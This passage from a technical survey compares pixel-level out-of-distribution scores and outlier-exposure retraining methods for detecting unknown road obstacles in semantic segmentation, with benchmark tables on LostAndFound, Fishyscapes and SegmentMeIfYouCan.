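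There is some evidence that maximum logit and energy scores work better than maximum softmax. *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2024) collects published results on StreetHazards, a simulated street dataset with 1,500 test images. Maximum softmax has an AUPRC of 7.5% and an FPR95 of 27.9%, maximum logit has 11.6% and 22.5%, and energy has 12.9% and 18.2%. The gains are consistent but small, and an AUPRC of 12.9% is still poor.

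Networks tend to produce larger logits for some classes than for others, so a correctly labelled pixel of one class can receive a higher uncertainty score than a doubtful pixel of another. Standardised max logit corrects for this by subtracting the predicted class's mean maximum logit, measured on the training images, and dividing by its standard deviation. It also suppresses high scores at boundaries. In the comparison by Nayal and colleagues, it reached 36.6% AUPRC and 14.5% FPR95 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, against 6.0% and 45.6% for maximum softmax. However, Rai and colleagues list it well behind maximum softmax on the small road obstacles of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, with an AUPRC of 3.4% against 15.7%.

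### Distance from familiar features

Before its final layer, a network represents each patch of the image by a feature vector $z$, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A distance score measures how far this vector lies from those of familiar classes. The Mahalanobis score describes each class $c$ by a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$:

$$u_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

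The covariance scales distance by the spread of the class's features in each direction. If road features have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of three units adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 9 in the second. The score requires one pass over the training images to estimate the means and covariances. It can fail when a single mean and covariance describe a class poorly, as seems likely for classes like "building", which includes brick walls and glass towers.

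Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the Gaussian assumption by measuring the distance to the closest stored example. PixOOD, a recent method of this kind, uses features from a frozen DINOv2 network. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it works. During training, a clustering step condenses the features of each class into 1,000 prototypes. For a new patch, PixOOD computes two numbers per class: the class logit $f_c(z)$ from a small added decoder, and the distance $d(z, k_c^*)$ to the nearest prototype. It then compares how likely this pair is for familiar patches of the class and for unfamiliar ones, which gives a ratio $r_c$. The final score is

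$$u_{\text{PixOOD}} = 1 - \max_c F_c(r_c)$$

Here $F_c(r_c)$ is the fraction of familiar patches of class $c$ whose ratio is no higher than this patch's. If a patch has a higher ratio than only 2% of road patches, and than an even smaller share of every other class, its score is 0.98. This makes the threshold easy to interpret, since a threshold of 0.95 should flag at most about 5% of patches that resemble the training data.

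PixOOD needs no outlier images, but its original version ran at only 4.3 frames per second on an embedded computer of the type used in vehicles, even with a small version of DINOv2 and images reduced to 640 pixels wide. De Martino and colleagues found that the final scoring step, which ran on the main processor, took most of the time. They replaced it with a precomputed table for each class and compiled the whole pipeline for the graphics processor. The new version ran at up to 75 frames per second on the embedded computer and 182 on a desktop machine.

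In the same study, the fast version with DINOv2 had an AUPRC of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8% under the standard LostAndFound evaluation, which counts only pixels on the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues counted the whole image, the AUPRC fell to 0.2% and the FPR95 rose to 70.5%. The version with the newer DINOv3 deteriorated similarly. A car using this score would therefore have to locate the road before relying on an alarm. The study measured accuracy at full resolution, so these results may not hold at the reduced resolution used on the embedded computer.

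### Gradient scores

Maag and Riedlinger instead score each pixel by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Training changes the weights in proportion to this gradient, and a well-trained network should have small gradients on familiar data. A large gradient at a pixel could therefore indicate something new. Computing the gradient requires a label, which an unknown object doesn't have, so they use either the predicted class or a uniform label that gives every class the same weight.

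Running a separate backward pass for each of a million pixels would take far too long. Maag and Riedlinger use only the weights of the final layer, for which they give a formula that splits into two factors. Leaving out a constant, their score with the uniform label is

$$u_{\text{gradient}} = \lVert p \rVert_{q} \cdot \lVert \psi \rVert_{q}, \qquad \lVert p \rVert_{q} = \Big(\sum_k p_k^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}$$

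where $\psi$ is the feature vector that enters the final layer and $q$ is 0.5 in their benchmark entry. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first factor is 2.68. It would be 1 for a certain pixel and 3 for a uniform one. The score therefore multiplies the spread of the probabilities by the size of the features.

This is probably a better description than "gradient". For a uniform label over $C$ classes, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1/C$, which is zero at a completely uncertain pixel. The score's formula has $p_k(1 - 1/C)$ instead. The mismatch does not affect the benchmark results, but it weakens the theoretical argument for the score.

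Computing the gradient score adds about 1% to the computation time, which rises from 3.02 to 3.05 seconds per image on the larger network. The network must end in a convolutional layer, as most do. ODIN, an older method, instead uses gradients to alter the input image slightly so that familiar and unfamiliar content are easier to separate, which requires a full backward pass.

The table shows Maag and Riedlinger's comparison, with AUPRC followed by FPR95 in per cent. The two parts of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* are RoadAnomaly21, which has unusual objects anywhere in the image, and RoadObstacle21, which has mostly small obstacles on the road.

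| Score | LostAndFound | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 30.1 / 33.2 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 28.0 / 72.1 |
| Entropy | 52.0 / 30.0 | 20.6 / 16.3 | 14.0 / 39.3 | 31.6 / 71.9 |
| Gradient | 69.3 / 9.8 | 16.5 / 19.7 | 26.9 / 36.6 | 42.8 / 56.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.0 / 12.9 | 20.9 / 13.1 | 32.9 / 8.7 | 20.0 / 87.0 |
| ODIN | 52.9 / 30.0 | 22.1 / 15.3 | 15.5 / 38.4 | 33.1 / 71.7 |
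| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.8 / 35.6 | 4.9 / 50.3 | 14.4 / 47.8 | 28.9 / 69.5 |
| Ensemble | 2.9 / 82.0 | 1.1 / 77.2 | 0.3 / 90.4 | 17.7 / 91.1 |

No score is best on every dataset. The gradient score is best on two datasets but worse than entropy on RoadObstacle21. Mahalanobis distance has by far the lowest FPR95 on Fishyscapes and nearly the highest on RoadAnomaly21. Most of the results come from public benchmark entries that use different networks, so small differences between scores mean little. The ensemble results are so bad that a problem with that particular entry seems more likely than a general failure of ensembles.

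### Running the network several times

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles score a pixel by the entropy of the averaged probabilities or by the mutual information between the runs. Test-time augmentation gets its runs from altered copies of the image, such as a mirrored or enlarged one, and maps the results back onto the original. It requires neither dropout layers nor additional networks, so it works with any trained network.

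Drawing many samples per image can be slow. Maag and Riedlinger measured 7.5 seconds per image for 25 dropout samples, against 3.0 seconds for a single run. In their U-SEG study, Smith and Ferrie found that the time rose roughly in proportion to the number of samples, and they also tested when the extra runs are worthwhile.

They compared 39 configurations. One was a single deterministic pass, and the others drew between 2 and 20 samples from three sources:

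- Monte Carlo dropout, with 3, 5 or 10 runs.
- One to five earlier frames of the same video, shifted to line up with the current frame.
- Test-time augmentation, by mirroring the image or rescaling it to 0.8 and 1.25 times its size.

Combining sources multiplies the number of samples, so three dropout runs with mirroring give six. Smith and Ferrie repeated the experiments with three backbones (ResNet50, Swin-B and DINOv2), two datasets (Cityscapes and the simulated VIPER) and three random seeds. They covered semantic segmentation and panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, such as two cars parked side by side.

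The configurations had to perform three tasks. Failure detection is ranking images by how wrong their label maps are. Calibration is matching confidence to accuracy, so that pixels with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The OoD task is telling an image with an inserted unknown object from the same image without it. Smith and Ferrie tested the OoD task only on Cityscapes images.

| Task | Are extra runs worthwhile? | Best uncertainty measure |
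|---|---|---|
| Failure detection, panoptic | Usually not, since the single pass did best | Entropy of the averaged prediction |
| Failure detection, semantic | Sometimes, and one source such as test-time augmentation is enough | Average entropy of the runs, roughly tied with a mix of softmax and mask scores |
| Calibration | Often, especially with combined sources in semantic segmentation | Maximum softmax (the only one tested) |
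| OoD images | Yes, with double-digit percentage gains | Mutual information |

Relative to the single pass, results ranged from about 100% worse to about 75% better, depending on the task, dataset and backbone. The worst cases were in panoptic calibration. Combining several sources mostly gave roughly the average of their separate results, with semantic calibration as the main exception.

Using earlier video frames seemed to work extremely well on the OoD task, but Smith and Ferrie attribute much of this to the experimental setup. The inserted object was absent from the earlier frames, so it was easy to detect as a change. On a real road, an obstacle would usually be visible for several frames. Using more frames made failure detection worse because alignment errors accumulated.

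DINOv2 generally performed worse than the other backbones on the OoD task, but the training difficulties mentioned above also made its label maps less accurate than ResNet50's on Cityscapes (75.2% mIoU against 77.4%).

For failure detection and the OoD task, Smith and Ferrie picked the best uncertainty measure for each configuration after seeing the results. Sampling had 11 measures to choose from and the single pass only six, which gives sampling a slight advantage. The OoD task also scored whole images, although a car has to identify which pixels are suspicious. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) found that the best methods for whole images were not necessarily the best for pixels, so the advantage of mutual information may not hold for pixels.

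Smith and Ferrie suggest starting with a single pass in a setting where errors are not critical. That seems right. Test-time augmentation is then the easiest addition if calibration matters or the single pass misses too many unknown objects.

### Networks that predict masks

The largest improvement in pixel scores came from Mask2Former, a different type of network. Its backbone extracts features, its pixel decoder brings them to a higher resolution, and its learned vectors, called queries (typically 100), each produce one mask with class probabilities. As described above, the scores $s_c$ for the known classes can all be low at the same pixel, in which case the pixel may belong to an unknown object.

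Nayal and colleagues built the RbA score ("rejected by all") on this property:

$$u_{\text{RbA}} = -\sum_c \tanh(s_c)$$

They argue that the queries behave like separate yes-or-no detectors, one for each class. To test this, they found the query that specialised in each class and switched off all the others. The IoU barely changed for most classes and dropped only for rare ones such as train, truck and bus.

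Summing over classes helps with edges. The following example compares RbA with one minus the highest class score, using made-up scores for three pixels.

| Pixel | Class scores | 1 − highest score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | Road 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.74 |
| Edge of the road | Road 0.50, pavement 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.88 |
| Unknown object | Road 0.03, car 0.02 | 0.97 | −0.05 |

Using only the highest score makes the edge look fairly suspicious. RbA adds the two moderate scores and rates the edge as even less suspicious than the middle of the road. RbA still misses an unknown object if a query covers it with a confident mask for a known class, such as a "person" mask over a tiger.

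Without outlier images, RbA reached an AUPRC of 86.1% and an FPR95 of 15.9% on RoadAnomaly21, where entropy had 31.6% and 71.9%. Most of this improvement comes from the network, not the formula. On the older RoadAnomaly set, the plain maximum-logit score on the same Mask2Former already had an AUPRC of 77.3%, and RbA raised it only to 78.5%. The formula mainly reduced false alarms, lowering FPR95 from 16.9% to 11.8% on RoadAnomaly and from 22.1% to 10.6% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound.

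The backbone matters even more. On RoadAnomaly, RbA had an FPR95 of 11.8% with Swin-B but 82.7% with ResNet-101, which is too high to be useful as a warning. A developer with an older backbone is therefore unlikely to match the published results just by changing the score.

Rai and colleagues had the same experience with Mask2Anomaly. Their score is one minus the highest class score, as in the table above. With a Mask2Former on a ResNet-50 backbone, it had an AUPRC of only 10.6% and an FPR95 of 89.4% on the public Fishyscapes LostAndFound images. They traced part of the problem to each query attending only to the region inside its current mask, and so missing anomalies in the background. Letting queries also attend to the region outside the mask raised the AUPRC to 32.4% and cut the FPR95 to 26.0%. Training with outlier images and filtering the result then raised the AUPRC to 69.4% and cut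 the FPR95 to 9.5%.

The filter sets the score to zero wherever the network predicts a "stuff" class, meaning a region without countable objects such as sky or vegetation, but keeps the scores of road pixels. It reduced FPR95 from 24.1% to 9.5% on this benchmark, but it can also remove correct detections. Maag and Riedlinger show an example in which their network labelled parts of a sloth crossing a street as vegetation and terrain. A filter of this kind would set the score for those parts to zero.

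Rai and colleagues also retrained RbA on their ResNet-50 backbone for a fairer comparison. Its AUPRC on RoadObstacle21 was then 46.0%, compared with 93.3% for Mask2Anomaly. They attribute RbA's poor detection of whole objects on LostAndFound to the tanh function. Replacing RbA's formula with their own simpler one raised the object-level F1 on that dataset from 0.4% to 40.7%. This supports the simpler formula for small obstacles, although the developers of a competing method ran the test.

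### Language models and large pretrained features

Methods from 2025 and 2026 add knowledge from networks trained on far more than street scenes. Several use CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to place matching images and texts close together. It can therefore measure how well an image region matches a phrase such as "a photo of a car".

Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use CLIP to check suspicious regions without retraining anything. They build on Maskomaly, which combines two maps from Mask2Former. The rejection map starts at 1 everywhere, and each confident mask $m_i$ with highest class probability $p_i$ lowers it to at most $1 - m_i p_i$. The acceptance map takes the highest value of $m_i p_i$ among four queries that tend to respond to anomalies. The initial score is

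$$u_{\text{initial}} = 0.6 \, S_{\text{reject}} + 0.4 \, S_{\text{accept}}$$

Yan and Elger then take the mask of the query that responds to the road, fill in its holes, and treat each filled area as a possible obstacle. They use CLIP to compare each area with descriptions of the 19 known classes and a few general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". If a known class scores above 0.8, they dismiss the area. Otherwise they assign it a score of 0.99.

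The approach is attractive for a developer who cannot retrain the network. However, it relies on query numbers that are specific to one trained network, such as number 20 for the road, so a retrained version would need new ones. An obstacle at the edge of the road may also leave a notch in the mask instead of a hole, and filling holes might then miss it.

He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, instead adapt the network to CLIP during training, which also uses outlier images. Their method, VL-Anomaly, adds up three measures of how well a pixel fits class $k$:

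$$u_{\text{VL}} = 1 - \max_k \left(0.7\, S_{\text{network}}^{(k)} + 0.2\, S_{\text{text}}^{(k)} + 0.1\, S_{\text{image}}^{(k)}\right)$$

The terms are the network's own confidence, the match between the pixel's features and the class name, and the match between the whole image and the class name. The last term is the same for every pixel, so it cannot locate an object by itself. VL-Anomaly clearly beat Mask2Anomaly on RoadAnomaly21, with an FPR95 of 3.5% against 14.6%. It was about equal on RoadAnomaly and slightly worse on RoadObstacle21, so the evidence for the language component is mixed.

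Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that most methods detect unfamiliar textures and therefore miss familiar things in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. LARAD computes one minus the highest class score from a mask-based DINOv2 network and selects all patches where this value is above 0.1. A small added branch processes only those patches and their surroundings to produce the final anomaly masks. The training images include background objects moved onto the road.

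### Current benchmark results

The table gives AUPRC followed by FPR95 in per cent. The PixOOD figures come from the comparison by Mu and colleagues, and the other figures for the newer methods come from their own papers. The RoadAnomaly results for the two softmax scores come from *RbA* by Nayal and colleagues.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly |
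|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without outlier images* | | | | |
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 / 72.1 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 20.6 / 68.4 |
| Entropy | 31.6 / 71.9 | 20.6 / 16.3 | 14.0 / 39.3 | 22.4 / 68.2 |
| RbA | 86.1 / 15.9 | 87.8 / 3.3 | 61.0 / 10.6 | 78.5 / 11.8 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 | 96.4 / 4.3 |
| *With outlier images* | | | | |
| RbA | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 | 70.8 / 6.3 | 85.4 / 6.9 |
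| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 | 69.4 / 9.5 | 79.7 / 13.5 |
| VL-Anomaly | 95.1 / 3.5 | 91.0 / 0.6 | – | 79.2 / 12.9 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.1 | 77.8 / 11.6 | 94.1 / 4.0 |

Outlier images improve RbA's results on all four datasets, but strong results are now possible without them. PixOOD uses none and leads on Fishyscapes LostAndFound and RoadAnomaly. On RoadAnomaly21, however, its FPR95 is 54.3%, compared with 2.5% for LARAD. LARAD is weaker on Fishyscapes. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. The choice between the two therefore depends partly on which objects a developer most needs to detect.

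Differences of a few points in such tables deserve little weight. For RbA on RoadAnomaly, *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* gives an AUPRC of 90.3%, while the original RbA paper gives 85.4%. For OoDDINO, another recent method, the same two-paper comparison is not available, but *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* gives 95.2%, while Mu and colleagues list 87.1%. Mu and colleagues also appear to mix results from two sets of Fishyscapes images. They list an AUPRC of 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly, apparently from the hidden test images, and 70.8% for RbA, from the public ones. The two methods score almost the same on the public images, as the table above shows.

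The table in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* also includes cDNP, a nearest-neighbour method that needs no additional training. It has an AUPRC of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 9.8% on RoadAnomaly, better than several methods trained on outlier images. The results for cDNP and PixOOD make feature distance the most promising option for a developer without outlier images, provided the system can restrict alarms to the road.

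### Matching the score to the constraint

| Constraint | Suitable score | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Only class probabilities are available | Entropy for unknown objects, maximum softmax for ordinary mistakes | False alarms at edges |
| Logits are available, with no time for extra computation | Energy or standardised max logit | Results that vary widely between datasets |
| Final-layer features are available and the network must stay frozen | Gradient score | Weak results on small road obstacles |
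| No outlier images, but a large pretrained network is available | Nearest-prototype distance, as in PixOOD | False alarms away from the road |
| The network predicts masks | RbA, or one minus the highest class score | Misses under a confident mask of a known class |
| Several runs per image are affordable | Test-time augmentation with mutual information | Gains that depend on the dataset and backbone |

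## Retraining the network to be uncertain about unknown objects

Most of the scores described so far use the network as it is. Entropy maximization retrains it on sample images of unknown objects, so that its class probabilities on such objects become nearly equal and the softmax entropy rises. Chan and colleagues applied this method to segmentation, using real photographs of objects instead of the noise that Hein and colleagues had used with whole-image classifiers.

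### A loss with two parts

The retraining minimizes a weighted sum of two average losses, one over ordinary street images and one over outlier images:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell_{\text{in}}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ell_{\text{out}}]$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. For a pixel with class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_q$ and true class $y$, the two losses are

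$$\ell_{\text{in}} = -\log p_y, \qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \log p_j$$

The first is the usual cross-entropy. The second needs no class label, because it treats all $q$ classes as equally correct.

Jensen's inequality shows where $\ell_{\text{out}}$ is smallest. For a convex function such as $-\log$, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The probabilities sum to 1, so their average is $1/q$, and therefore

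$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_j (-\log p_j) \;\ge\; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{q}\sum_j p_j\Big) = \log q$$

Equality holds only if all the probabilities are the same. The softmax entropy reaches its maximum at that point, which gives the method its name.

With 19 classes, the minimum loss is log 19, or about 2.94. Suppose the network assigns a pixel on an unknown object a probability of 0.982 for road and 0.001 for each of the other 18 classes. The loss is (0.018 + 18 × 6.908)/19 = 6.55. The derivative of $\ell_{\text{out}}$ with respect to the logit of class $j$ is $p_j - 1/q$, which is 0.93 for road and −0.05 for every other class. A training step therefore lowers the road logit a lot and raises the others a little, which narrows the gap that made the network confident.

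The loss and the entropy are both optimal at the same output, but they rank other outputs differently. If 18 classes share the probability equally and the remaining class gets one in a million, the normalised entropy is already 0.98, but the loss is 3.47. Training therefore keeps adjusting the network until it rules out no class, which is stricter than an entropy-based detector needs.

### The training recipe

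Chan and colleagues started from DeepLabv3+, a convolutional segmentation network that Nvidia had trained on Cityscapes. They took the outliers from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. They removed every photograph that contained an instance of a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, and every photograph less than 480 pixels high or wide. This left 46,751 images.

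In each epoch, or pass through the training data, they mixed 297 random COCO images with all 2,975 Cityscapes training images. They trained for 4 epochs on 480×480-pixel crops, with $\lambda = 0.9$, so the network was trained on at most 1,188 COCO images, about 2.5% of the collection. Retraining doesn't change the architecture, and the network needs no extra forward passes to produce its entropy scores.

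Chan and colleagues tested the retrained network on the LostAndFound test split and on "Fishyscapes validation", which here means the 30 public Cityscapes images with pasted objects. The table gives AUPRC followed by FPR95, both as fractions. The first six rows use DeepLabv3+. DualGCN is a weaker network, which they retrained for 11 epochs with $\lambda = 0.25$. Image resynthesis means reconstructing the photograph from the label map and looking for differences from the original.

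| Method | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes validation | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy after retraining | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.81 / 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Entropy | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.90 |
| ODIN | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.39 / 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.55 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.55 / 0.14 | 0.90 |
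| DualGCN, entropy after retraining | 0.51 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.76 |
| DualGCN, entropy | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.07 / 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Image resynthesis (PSPNet) | 0.41 / – | – | 0.80 |

On the hidden Fishyscapes Static images, the retrained DeepLabv3+ had an AUPRC of 0.87, compared with 0.30 for image resynthesis and 0.62 for a method that estimates how common the network's features are. Those two methods used less accurate segmentation networks, which may explain part of the gap.

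Not every object stood out clearly after retraining. The median entropy of object pixels in LostAndFound rose from 0.29 to only 0.59, whereas the median for the pasted Fishyscapes objects was 0.87 after retraining.

Label accuracy fell by one point of mIoU for DeepLabv3+ but by four points for DualGCN, which is a large drop for a system that mostly encounters known objects. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* reports drops of 1.6 points for entropy maximization and 2.5 points for RbA trained with outliers in its own experiments. A developer should probably expect a loss of one to four points and measure it on the actual network.

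Raising an alarm can also reduce accuracy, because it replaces the labels of ordinary pixels. Chan and colleagues counted every pixel above an entropy threshold as an extra "unknown" class and recomputed the mIoU on Cityscapes. The mIoU barely changed for thresholds of 0.3 and above. At 0.2, it fell by 0.05 for the original network and by 0.03 for the retrained one. The retrained network still raises many false alarms, and Chan and colleagues' method includes a segment classifier to remove them.

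### Which outlier images help

The void regions of Cityscapes are the easiest outliers to obtain, because developers already have them. Chan and colleagues tried these before COCO. The retrained network became better at recognising void objects in other Cityscapes images, but its AUPRC on LostAndFound fell from 0.46 to 0.17 because the entropy also rose on many ordinary pixels. Chan and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of diversity in the void regions.

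A void classifier, which adds a twentieth class and trains it on the same void regions, also performs poorly. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan and colleagues report that it reaches an AUPRC of 4.8% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a version of LostAndFound without people and bicycles, compared with 77.9% for entropy maximization with COCO. On RoadObstacle21, the figures are 10.4% and 76.0%. The two methods differ in both their outliers and their loss, so the failed retraining on void regions is clearer evidence that the choice of images matters.

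COCO images also differ in how useful they are. Runtas and Petković (2024), in *Neural Network Meta Classifier*, noticed that the helpful ones tend to show well-separated objects with clear boundaries. These properties are hard to measure, so they used the share of pixels labelled as OoD as a stand-in. They trained one network on images with at most 20% OoD pixels and another on images with at least 80%. The table gives AUPRC followed by FPR95.

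| Outlier images | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.25 / 0.19 |
| All filtered COCO images | 0.75 / 0.15 | 0.64 / 0.17 |
| At most 20% OoD pixels | 0.78 / 0.09 | 0.73 / 0.12 |
| At least 80% OoD pixels | 0.48 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.31 |

Retraining on images almost filled with unknown objects hardly improved the AUPRC. It made the FPR95 worse on Fishyscapes but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 on LostAndFound. It apparently raised the scores of the lowest-scoring object pixels, but false alarms among the highest scores kept the AUPRC low.

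Clear boundaries are a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not separate their effect from other factors. Images with few OoD pixels also contain smaller objects, and the test obstacles are small. The subsets may also differ in their object categories. A developer can still use the 20% rule without knowing which factor matters, since it only requires counting labelled pixels.

### How well the original results hold up

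The row for all filtered COCO images is also a rerun of the original recipe. On LostAndFound, the two studies used the same test split and starting network, and their scores before retraining were the same. After retraining, the rerun had nearly the same AUPRC as the original (0.75 against 0.76) but a higher FPR95 (0.15 against 0.09).

The match is less certain on the other test set. Runtas and Petković call it Fishyscapes Static, which could mean either the public or the hidden images. Their scores before retraining are close to the original scores on the public images, so they probably used those. In that case, the AUPRC after retraining was 0.64 in the rerun and 0.81 in the original. If they used the hidden images, the original AUPRC was 0.87, and the gap is larger.

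A third set of results falls in between. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists entropy maximization with an AUPRC of 0.71 on LostAndFound, 0.73 on the 30 public Static images, and only 0.41 on real obstacles in the public part of Fishyscapes LostAndFound.

All three studies report a large improvement over plain entropy, but 0.81 on pasted objects looks like the top of the range. Runtas and Petković report a lower figure, and an unlucky training run does not explain it, because they report the best of many runs for each set of images. That choice also makes their results optimistic, so a developer who trains only once may well get less.

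### Pasting outliers into street scenes

Whole outlier photographs differ from the scenes a car has to handle, where a single unknown object appears among familiar ones. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021), in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, first trained their network on whole street images and whole outlier images. It worked well on test images that were entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar, but poorly on mixed ones.

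They then cut objects out of ImageNet photographs along their bounding boxes, shrank them and pasted them at random places in street images. The network could then detect outliers within ordinary scenes. Drawing patch sizes at random from a wide range, 0.1% to 10% of the image, gave the best results.

This seems to conflict with the success of entropy maximization with whole COCO images. The experiment by Runtas and Petković may explain the difference, since the COCO images that helped were those where the outliers took up little of the picture. Such an image already shows an object in its surroundings, much like a scene with an object pasted in.

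Bevandić and colleagues also use a different output. Their network has two heads, which are separate final parts that share the same features. The first assigns the known classes, and its loss excludes the pasted outlier pixels, which is meant to protect the label map. The second estimates the probability that a pixel is an outlier. When that probability exceeds a threshold, the outlier label replaces the class label.

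They left familiar objects, such as taxis and trams, in the ImageNet images. They filled each training batch with roughly equal shares of street and outlier images, so that correctly labelled cars far outnumber the cars mislabelled as outliers. This saves work, but it relies on the known classes being common in the street images, so a rare class such as train has less protection.

### Learning to abstain

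Tian and colleagues argue that maximizing uncertainty on outliers can also make the network less certain about ordinary classes, such as trees and bushes. Their method, PEBAL, adds an "abstain" class to the known ones and combines it with the energy score. On pasted COCO objects it pushes the energy up, and on ordinary pixels it pushes it down:

$$\ell_{\text{energy}} = \begin{cases} \max(0,\, E + 12)^2 & \text{ordinary pixel} \\ \max(0,\, -6 - E)^2 & \text{outlier pixel} \end{cases}$$

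Here $E$ is the energy score from the previous section, computed over the known classes. The loss is zero once ordinary pixels have energies below −12 and outlier pixels have energies above −6, which leaves a gap between the two groups.

The abstention loss for an ordinary pixel with true class $y$ has the form

$$\ell_{\text{abstain}} = -\log\Big(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\Big), \qquad a = E^2$$

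A larger penalty $a$ gives the network less credit for abstaining. At an energy of −12 the penalty is 144, so abstaining with full certainty earns as much credit as giving the right class a probability of 0.007. At an energy of −2 the penalty is 4, and the equivalent probability is 0.25. The network therefore gets substantial credit for abstaining only where the pixel already matches the known classes badly. Two further terms encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar energies and keep anomalies sparse.

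PEBAL retrains only the final block of the network, which has 1.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 137.1 million in full entropy maximization. An epoch took about 12 minutes instead of 26, and the mIoU fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points.

Tian and colleagues compared the parts of their loss on LostAndFound, using pasted COCO objects each time.

| Training loss | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
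| Entropy maximization with an extra class | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Energy only | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstention only, fixed penalty | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Energy and abstention | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| Energy and abstention with both further terms | 78.3% | 0.8% |

The combined loss was clearly better than either part. Pasting alone does not seem to explain the gain, because entropy maximization with pasted objects did slightly worse than the original method with whole images (69.0% against 71.2%). This comparison is imperfect because the table's first row includes an extra class.

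PEBAL's advantage disappeared on RoadObstacle21, which includes night scenes, snow and road surfaces unlike those in Cityscapes. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* reports an AUPRC of 5.0% and an FPR95 of 12.7% for PEBAL, against 85.1% and 0.8% for entropy maximization. Even maximum softmax has a higher AUPRC than PEBAL, at 15.7%. The cause is unclear, but PEBAL's LostAndFound results alone are not enough reason to choose it.

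### Outliers from an image generator

An image generator can add an outlier to a scene with matching light and perspective. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) did this for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used Stable Diffusion to paint them over known objects or onto empty road.

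When prompted to replace a car with something else, such as a penguin, the generator sometimes produced another car. A second model therefore checked each result, tightened the boxes, restored the original image where a known object had reappeared, and discarded empty boxes. It identified 1,307 regenerated cars. Restoring these regions raised the detector's average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%, so poorly checked outliers can harm the recognition of known objects.

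Ilyas and colleagues also varied how many of the synthetic outliers they kept. On RoadObstacle, average precision was 12.0% with none, 46.4% with a quarter and 48.7% with all. For known objects, it fell from 40.4% to 40.0% and then 38.7%. A quarter of the outliers thus gave most of the improvement on RoadObstacle with only a small drop on known objects. These results are for boxes, and the best share for segmentation may be different.

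### What recent segmentation methods use

Pasting objects from COCO or ADE20K is still a common strategy, according to Yan and Elger (2026). For example, *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) blends COCO objects into Cityscapes images. He et al. caution that the benefit depends on how diverse and relevant the outlier images are.

The older entropy loss also works on newer networks. The survey applied it to a DINOv2 network with a simple decoder. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, it raised the AUPRC from 36.9% to 85.4% and cut the FPR95 from 14.9% to 1.2%. On RoadObstacle21, the AUPRC rose from 42.7% to 81.5%. The mIoU of the label map fell by about 2 points.

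A developer who cannot accept that loss can leave the segmentation network unchanged and train a separate module on the outliers. The survey describes one such method, UEM, which compares how likely a pixel is under the outlier model and under the original one. UEM has an AUPRC of 94.4% on RoadObstacle21 and 81.0% on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

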